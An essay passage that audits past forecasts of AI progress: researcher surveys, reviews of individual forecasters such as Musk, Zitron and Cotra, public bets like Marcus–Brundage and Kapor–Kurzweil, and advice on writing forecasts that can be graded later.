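Nobody can grade those dates yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller milestones. In June 2023, Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected too early and six they had expected too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example was the high school history essay, which he said they had predicted for exactly the right year, 2023.

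Grace and colleagues' own paper gives a median forecast of 9.6 years for the essay, or 2026. They asked the question in two ways and averaged the answers, while Alexander appears to have used only one version. On the published medians, the surveyed researchers look less accurate and their errors form a clearer pattern. AI answered factual questions, wrote essays and transcribed speech sooner than they expected. But it did not meet their forecasts of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2022 or beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019.

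The 2022 researchers seemed to do much worse. By June 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than they had predicted and none had come later, but none could have come later by then because all their median dates were 2024 or later. Better evidence against them is that three of the nine had already happened when they answered. For example, they expected a program to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

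Alexander suspects that many answers reflect how hard a problem feels, so that "about six years" means "hard but not impossible" whatever the current year. The typical milestone date did move three years later between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

#### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics.

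| Milestone | Expected date | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for university students | 2050 (2016 survey) | In late 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 papers, where the best student had scored 90 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals, without human help | About 2060 (2016), about 2045 (2023) | AI proves theorems of this standard, but people still choose many of the problems |
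| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input | About 2050 (2023) | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

The last forecast looked 27 years ahead and was about 24 years too late. The question let people give the AI a list of problems, so it doesn't matter that humans chose the subject. Forecasters who answered a narrower question did better, but still expected a long wait. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which will take longer than finding the proof.

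In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, to explain why such dates are so hard to guess. They argued that people can estimate how long steady work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. Forecasts about AI and mathematics have erred in both directions. Simon's was too early, as he expected a computer to produce an important theorem by 1967. But the three errors in the table all depend on the same improvement in reasoning, so they are closer to one large error than to three separate ones.

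The researchers also seem to have thought their own kind of work was especially safe. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years and AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondent had studied. In 2023 Grace's team asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. People who know a job well may see more of its difficulties, or they may not like to think of it as automatable.

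#### How wording moved the dates

The dates forecast in 2023 for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, though the questions are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability.

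Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile the conflicting answers. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the conflict. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Those asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

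A second difference in wording changed the forecasts, although it should not have. Half the respondents gave the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others said how likely it would be after a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both sets of answers describe how the event's probability rises over time, yet the first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

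The date a survey gives is therefore weak evidence of when something will happen, but changes between surveys are more believable because the wording stayed the same. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast gave 34 years, down from 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Forecast dates also depend on the definition used. In Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013, the median date for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040, about 20 years earlier than the 2016 survey's date for the harder test.

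### Jessica Taylor's review of forecasts about 2025

Surveys mostly poll researchers who work out of the public eye. Jessica Taylor's review, *2025 in AI predictions*, covers people who post bold claims online, along with a few executives. Of its 12 forecasts about 2025, Taylor marked one correct, one partly correct and ten false to some degree. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth, her own, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle.

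The sceptic Gary Marcus made the correct forecast, which was that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. The failed forecasts included a claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and a claim that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam. The best score Taylor found on that test was 37.2%.

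Several of her grades are open to argument:

- **Dangerous abilities.** Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, expected AI in 2025 to gain abilities that could cause a very serious incident. Taylor marked this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. An ability can exist before anyone misuses it, so "cannot be judged" would be fairer.
- **Code.** She graded Dario Amodei's forecast about code false "in the relevant sense", because she does not think the number of lines is a relevant measure. But Amodei was talking about who writes the code, so lines are a fair measure, and for code merged at Anthropic the forecast failed on that measure too.
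- **A smaller model.** One forecast said that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit on modest hardware by the third quarter. DeepSeek released one with similar scores in the fourth, and Taylor called the forecast "false, but close".

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor marked the forecast false, but OpenAI's agents solved one less than nine months after McLau's deadline. A list of missed deadlines would include McLau but not the researchers who expected such a result around 2050, even though they were wrong by about 24 years.

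Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive AI, so her sample would probably have been too optimistic regardless of what the field as a whole believed.

### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk has given dates for both self-driving cars and general AI. The table lists some of the best known.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
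| December 2015 | Teslas capable of complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Mostly false", according to Taylor |
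| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" if not that year | End of 2026 | Due this month |

Elon Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars moved back by about a year for every year that passed. In 2015 he expected full autonomy by 2017, and in 2019 he expected a huge driverless fleet by 2020. When Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car.

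His dates for AI have moved much less than his dates for cars. Between 2020 and 2025, his deadline for AI that is smarter than people slipped by only about a year. That date could still be wrong, but expecting it to slip as the car dates did means assuming that software progresses like a product that has to be safe on public roads.

The 2025 forecast is also hard to grade because the word "anything" is ambiguous. It most naturally means "everything", in which case AI will almost certainly miss the deadline, since the best agents still fail at most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But it could also mean "at least one thing", and AI had already beaten people at chess before the forecast was made.

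The table shows that Musk's confident predictions about Tesla's cars were repeatedly too early, but it can't be used to calculate a hit rate because it is a list of famous misses.

### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

AI sceptics seldom face the same scrutiny. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, the writer he had seen cited most often as an AI critic. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped untestable predictions and some that ChatGPT had misread.

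The failures he describes are clear. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 17% at Microsoft and 15% at Google's parent company. Zitron also said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline. Zitron repeatedly argued that AI models could not get much better, but they did.

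Luu also defended Zitron on one point. A Reddit user had said that Zitron wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of the record because it was almost bound to come true.

The audit has other weaknesses. Luu started it after seeing someone mock Zitron's predictions, so he did not choose his subject blindly. He graded alone, with open contempt for Zitron's reasoning, and expects the post to contain several errors. He had already corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Even so, the companies' accounts show that Zitron's claims about revenue were wrong.

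Zitron's future predictions will be harder to audit. After some of his earlier ones failed, he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer claims with dates after that.

Some other sceptics have been more accurate than Zitron. Taylor's review found that Marcus was right about 2025, and most of the cautious dates Rodney Brooks set in 2018 have held up so far. Marcus and Brooks doubted that particular things would happen by particular dates, whereas Zitron said that progress would stop and that growing companies were dying.

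### Who was too early and who was too late

The next table sorts the evidence by kind of claim, and includes forecasts described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Too early or too high | Too late or too low | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | *AI 2027* on software tests | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Fair, but many tests rise together |
| Scientific results | Simon; McLau by nine months | Researcher surveys, superforecasters, most experts | Strong for mathematics, weak elsewhere |
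| Revenue | No clear case | Most forecasters; Zitron | Fair, but from a few companies in one boom |
| Deployment | Musk on cars; Amodei on code, by up to a year | Forecasters on the share of work done with AI | Thin, and selected for misses |
| Robotics | The 2016 survey on folding laundry | No clear case | Very thin |
| Jobs | Hinton on radiologists; the claim about Manus | No clear case | Very thin, and too soon to judge most forecasts |

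#### Test scores and revenue

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI's test scores, but not always. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Digest survey's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue, and too high on how prominent a public issue AI would become.

Specialists' forecasts can still be far too low on a single test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of hard programming problems on which the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

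#### Deployment, robotics and jobs

Forecasts about the physical world have more often been too early. One explanation is that a car or household robot, unlike a proof, can't succeed just by being correct. It has to work in places its makers don't control, and people must then buy, insure and trust it. This fits Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars and the laundry milestone, but few forecasts about robots have been graded, and critics collected many of the famous ones because they failed.

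Software deployment may be different. Forecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel underestimated how much work people would do with AI by the end of 2025. The panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030, up from 2%, according to Taylor's review. That forecast will be a better test, because it covers the whole economy and nobody picked it for having failed.

#### Executives and forecasters

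The common summary fits mathematics and revenue, where forecasters' predictions were too low. It also fits Musk's predictions about cars. The evidence on executives in general is poor, because only Musk and Amodei have more than a handful of graded forecasts and most lists of executives' forecasts include only misses.

Executives usually volunteer dates for general AI or their own products, while forecasters answer other people's questions about test scores and revenue. The difference in subject could explain part of the apparent difference between the two groups, and volunteering could explain another part. In AI Impacts' comparison, the dates AI researchers volunteered were about a decade earlier than those researchers gave when asked.

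A proper test would ask both groups the same question, and their forecasts about the Millennium problems come close to that. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one. Later that year the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027. Hassabis gave no date or probability, so an auditor cannot score him against the panel, but a listener who took him seriously would have been less surprised when OpenAI solved one than a listener who relied on the panel.

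There is no comparable case for jobs. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment by now have been right, but the small effect so far is also consistent with forecasts of a large effect in 2030. Forecasts about mathematics were decades too late, but someone choosing a career should not assume that forecasts about jobs are too.

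## Making forecasts that others can check later

Auditors spend much of their time guessing at details the forecaster could have written down in a few lines. Forecasters can include these details when they make a forecast, and journalists can ask for them. Institutions that rely on forecasts, such as ministries and pension funds, can refuse to use any forecast that lacks them.

### Registering a forecast

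1. State a probability and a date. For a quantity, give a middle estimate and a range, and say how likely the range is to contain the answer.
2. Name the measure, the threshold and the publication that will report the figure.
3. Name a judge who doesn't work for you and has agreed to do it.
4. Say what happens if the measure disappears. Either name a substitute or declare the forecast void.
5. Store a copy that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, such as a page in a public web archive.
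6. Set a date for review, and publish the result whatever it is.

A company that has to keep a forecast secret can publish a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing one word changes the code, so the company can later release the text and prove that it is the original. But a company could publish hashes of two opposite forecasts and release only the forecast that came true, so it should number its hashes and promise to release every text.

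Even forecasters who grade their own predictions every year can leave a key term undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the latest State of AI Report ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). The LEAP expert panel defines it as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person would cost.

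#### A vague remark, rewritten

*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Sam Altman as saying, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". The deadline is clear, because the term ends on 20 January 2029. But "probably" could mean anything above 50%, and "developed" could mean on sale to customers or running in a laboratory. A checkable version might read:

> There is a 70% chance that by 20 January 2029 an AI system on public sale will do at least 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as a human professional, according to the index's own published results. If the index closes, a majority vote of the LEAP panel will decide, using the panel's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle disputes. This forecast is due for review on 20 January 2028.

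The best published score on that index is 41.3%, so the forecast could easily fail. The 70% and the choice of test are suggestions, and nobody should grade Altman on them unless he accepts them. A reporter could send him the rewritten forecast and print his corrections. The organisations named in it would also have to agree.

#### Questions for an interviewer

Most interviews leave no time to draft criteria, but a few short questions can get much of the same information:

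- If you're right, what will we see that we can't see today?
- By what date?
- How likely is that, from 0% to 100%?
- Where could our audience look up the answer?
- Is this a forecast, or your company's target?
- Does it depend on anything, such as new laws or the supply of chips?
- What could happen in the next year that would make you less sure?
- What did you predict last time, and what happened?

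If there is time for only two questions, the most useful are what exactly will happen and by when, since an auditor can estimate a probability but can't supply either of those. People who refuse to give a probability will often make a comparison, such as whether the event is more likely than a coin landing heads. If the speaker won't give a date either, the writer can report that in the article.

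### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, published a set of forecasts in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. All of them are due at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by then, and about a 20% chance of completing each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

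| Field | About 80% likely | August verdict | About 20% likely | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible this year |
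| Designing games | A two-hour story game as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra registered these forecasts better than almost any executive does, but the judging was informal. For tasks that would cost too much to test, she planned to rely on "my friends who really understand current AI capabilities", whom she didn't name. In August she graded the forecasts with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer conflicted with this, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's.

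Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper shows why exact wording matters. By August, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra felt that it had beaten her forecast "in spirit". But her wording was "write a paper", and several people told her that AI still explained its research too badly to do that. An auditor should grade the forecast as worded and leave it open until the deadline.

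The wording of another task changed. In a January copy of the post, the task is to reach a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 comparable to that of "a top player". The August review quotes the task as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier. The AI agents she reviewed were far below both standards, so the verdict is the same. If they had scored between the two, the verdict would have depended on which copy the auditor had saved.

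#### Four out of five

Cotra wrote that she expected to get four of the five easier forecasts right. Getting exactly four right would match that 80% rate, but it would be weak evidence of good calibration. If the five results are independent and each task had an 80% chance, she would get exactly four right 41% of the time. She would do so 26% of the time if each task had a 60% chance, and 33% of the time if each had a 90% chance. Four successes would therefore favour 80% over 60% by only about 1.6 to 1.

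They would rule out a very large mistake. If the true chance of success on each task were 20%, four or more of the five would succeed less than 1% of the time. But all five depend partly on how fast AI improves, so even this conclusion is less secure than it looks.

Other results wouldn't prove much either. If each prediction really had an 80% chance of coming true, she would get all five right about a third of the time and three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Five successes would give her a Brier score of 0.04, better than the 0.16 for four, even though her forecasts implied an average of four successes.

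Four successes would not show that her other forecasts were sound, either. In January, her middle estimate was that by December AI could complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

### Public bets

A bet gives the forecaster an opponent, who has good reason to argue about the wording at the start and to remember the deadline. The stakes also imply a probability. A bettor breaks even on average when the chance of winning equals

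own stake / (own stake + opponent's stake)

Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 needs at least a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. The table applies this calculation to four bets about AI.

| Bet | Stakes | Implied probability | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage backs AI to do eight of ten hard tasks; Gary Marcus bets against | $20,000 to $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 | Open |
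| Ray Kurzweil backs a computer to pass the Turing test; Mitchell Kapor bets against | Equal, $20,000 in total | 50% | End of 2029 | Open |
| Tamay Besiroglu backs AI to write a top mathematics paper; Daniel Litt bets against | $250 to $750 | 25% | March 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| Remmelt backs an AI market crash; Marcus (not Gary Marcus) bets against | $5,000 to $25,000 | 17% | End of 2026 | A crash is almost ruled out |

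The probability implied by the odds is only a limit on what each side believes. Brundage should think he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus could accept the bet if he thought Brundage's chance was anything below that. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

#### Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, from following the plot of an unseen film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Judges acceptable to both men will decide whether AI could do each task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can be credited with a task even if nobody has tried to have it do that task.

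Brundage needs AI to manage at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so he needs at least one of those even if AI manages the other seven. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage* reproduces a complaint that Marcus could win even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery but failed to write the book. That could happen only if AI also failed at two other tasks.

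The 91% may overstate the confidence Brundage needed to take the bet. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only which charities get the money. If Brundage thinks Marcus's choice of charity is nearly as good as his own, he loses little by being wrong.

In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. About a year later, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the bet's ten tasks, and maybe none had solved any. AI's progress in mathematics since then should help with one task, turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, but may not help with the rest. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI’s giant math*, objected that OpenAI had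 disclosed too little about its latest results for anyone to tell whether they would carry over to other fields. Whether they carry over matters because the bet does not allow a completely separate system for each task.

#### Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if people who chat with it by text can't reliably tell it from a human. They staked $20,000 in total, which will go to the winner's chosen charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*).

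The one-line version of the bet left a lot open, including whether "by 2029" meant the start or the end of that year. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives detailed rules, which set the deadline at the end of the year. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must fool at least two judges and also be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. To prepare for the 27-year wait, the rules provide substitutes in case either bettor is unavailable, and allow changes only for stated reasons such as unfairness.

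The detail proved useful in 2014, when people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, although he stood to gain if the claim was accepted.

Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win. On Barnett's 2020 question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*, Metaculus users gave him an 85% chance in late 2025. A few months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60%. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* suggests that no company will train an AI to lie well enough about being human, in which case Kurzweil could lose even if AI had the ability he predicted.

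#### Settling early

Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet in March 2025 that AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by March 2030. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms, which allow $100,000 of computing per paper and make Litt the judge. It is usually a mistake to let a bettor judge, but Litt was harder on himself than the terms required. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In August he conceded, telling Be Giant in *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that it "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon.

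An auditor should record Litt's concession and leave the forecast unresolved. His change of mind is good evidence about where mathematics is heading, but it doesn't show that AI has written such a paper.

### Platforms, markets and long waits

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are free to join, so people without money can build a record. The drawback is that users who answer carelessly lose only their reputation.

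In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so readers usually take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Monthly wagers in these markets rose from $100 million in early 2024 to $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*.

Prediction markets work best over months. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how traders reacted when the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The price of a share that paid out if the company reached a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90 cents to 76, then recovered to 83. A reader could see within days that traders expected little lasting damage.

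Long waits make prediction market prices unreliable as probabilities, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or about 61 cents, today. Suppose an event is certain to happen, and shares that will pay a dollar in ten years trade at 75 cents. The price implies a 25% chance that the event won't happen, but nobody has a reason to correct it, because buying at 75 cents earns less than 3% a year and betting against the event loses the whole stake.

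The same arithmetic can keep the price of an impossible event as high as 39 cents, because anyone who bets against it has to lock up money for ten years. For an event with a true chance of 50%, traders can't profitably correct any price between about 31 and 69 cents. With a one-year wait, that range shrinks to between 48 and 52 cents. A market that pays interest on traders' money can remove most of the problem.

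Long Bets, the site that hosts the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, has a similar weakness. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, a 2017 analysis, assumes that money in the site's fund grows by 3% a year, while shares elsewhere earn 7%. At the site's even odds, a bettor would then need a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet, or a 73% chance of winning a ten-year bet, to raise more for charity than by simply investing the stake. Beyond about 18 years, even a bettor who was certain to win would raise more by investing.

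On those assumptions, a $10,000 stake in a 27-year bet turns into about $44,000 if the bettor wins. The bettor could have had $62,000 by investing the money instead. The publicity may still make such a bet worthwhile, but nobody has a financial reason to make one.

### Objections

Bets favour the rich, who can risk sums that would ruin other people. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his remarks on AGI. Two years later, Marcus described a $10 million offer to bet against another of Musk's forecasts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of*. Few researchers could match either sum, while Musk could easily afford to lose both. Refusing a bet is therefore poor evidence that somebody is insincere. But the stakes don't have to be large. Besiroglu's $250 was enough to get precise terms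 and a public concession, and people can record forecasts on a platform without staking any money.

A person who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on a bet after it happens. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose he gives the pessimist $1,000 now, and she agrees to repay $2,000 in ten years if humanity survives. At 5% interest the $1,000 would grow to $1,629, so she gains on average if she puts the chance of catastrophe above about 19%. The sceptic has to trust her to keep enough money to repay him, though she has less reason to save if she expects a catastrophe. She might also get better terms from a bank. A commenter who offered Cotra bets of up to $10,000 raised the possibility of loans. For catastrophes, a published probability may be more practical because it doesn't require an opponent. Cotra, for example, gave a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose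 control of AI by the end of 2026.

The complaint that checkable questions crowd out important ones is harder to answer. Cotra admits that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The bet on a market crash has the same problem. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue below $8.5 billion. Those numbers are easy to check, but share prices and investment could collapse without revenue falling that far. In a later comment on the piece, Remmelt lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in eight, though he still thought a crash fairly likely.

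Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing tests from real work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives dated probabilities for tasks its author does at work, such as moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. AI passes if the author would want to use the result. Some important questions will still be hard to measure. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. No company will run that experiment, so a panel would have to judge the forecast, which is still better than leaving the question out.

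Precise forecasters also get blamed for misses that vague ones escape. Cotra forecast that the leading AI companies would have combined yearly revenue of about $17 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.5 billion. Someone who had predicted "strong growth" would have looked right. But because Cotra had written down a number, she could look for the cause of the miss. Her starting figure of $4.5 billion may have been too low. If it was really $6.4 billion, as a friend estimated, the same growth rate would have given a forecast of about $24 billion.

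Institutions can reduce the penalty for precision by publishing, next to a person's hit rate, the share of their forecasts that anyone could grade. Suppose one executive makes ten checkable forecasts and gets six right, while another makes nine vague forecasts and one checkable forecast that comes true. Their hit rates are 60% and 100%, but the shares of their forecasts that can be checked are 100% and 10%. Newspapers could do something similar by printing "gave no date" after a vague forecast, just as they print "declined to comment".
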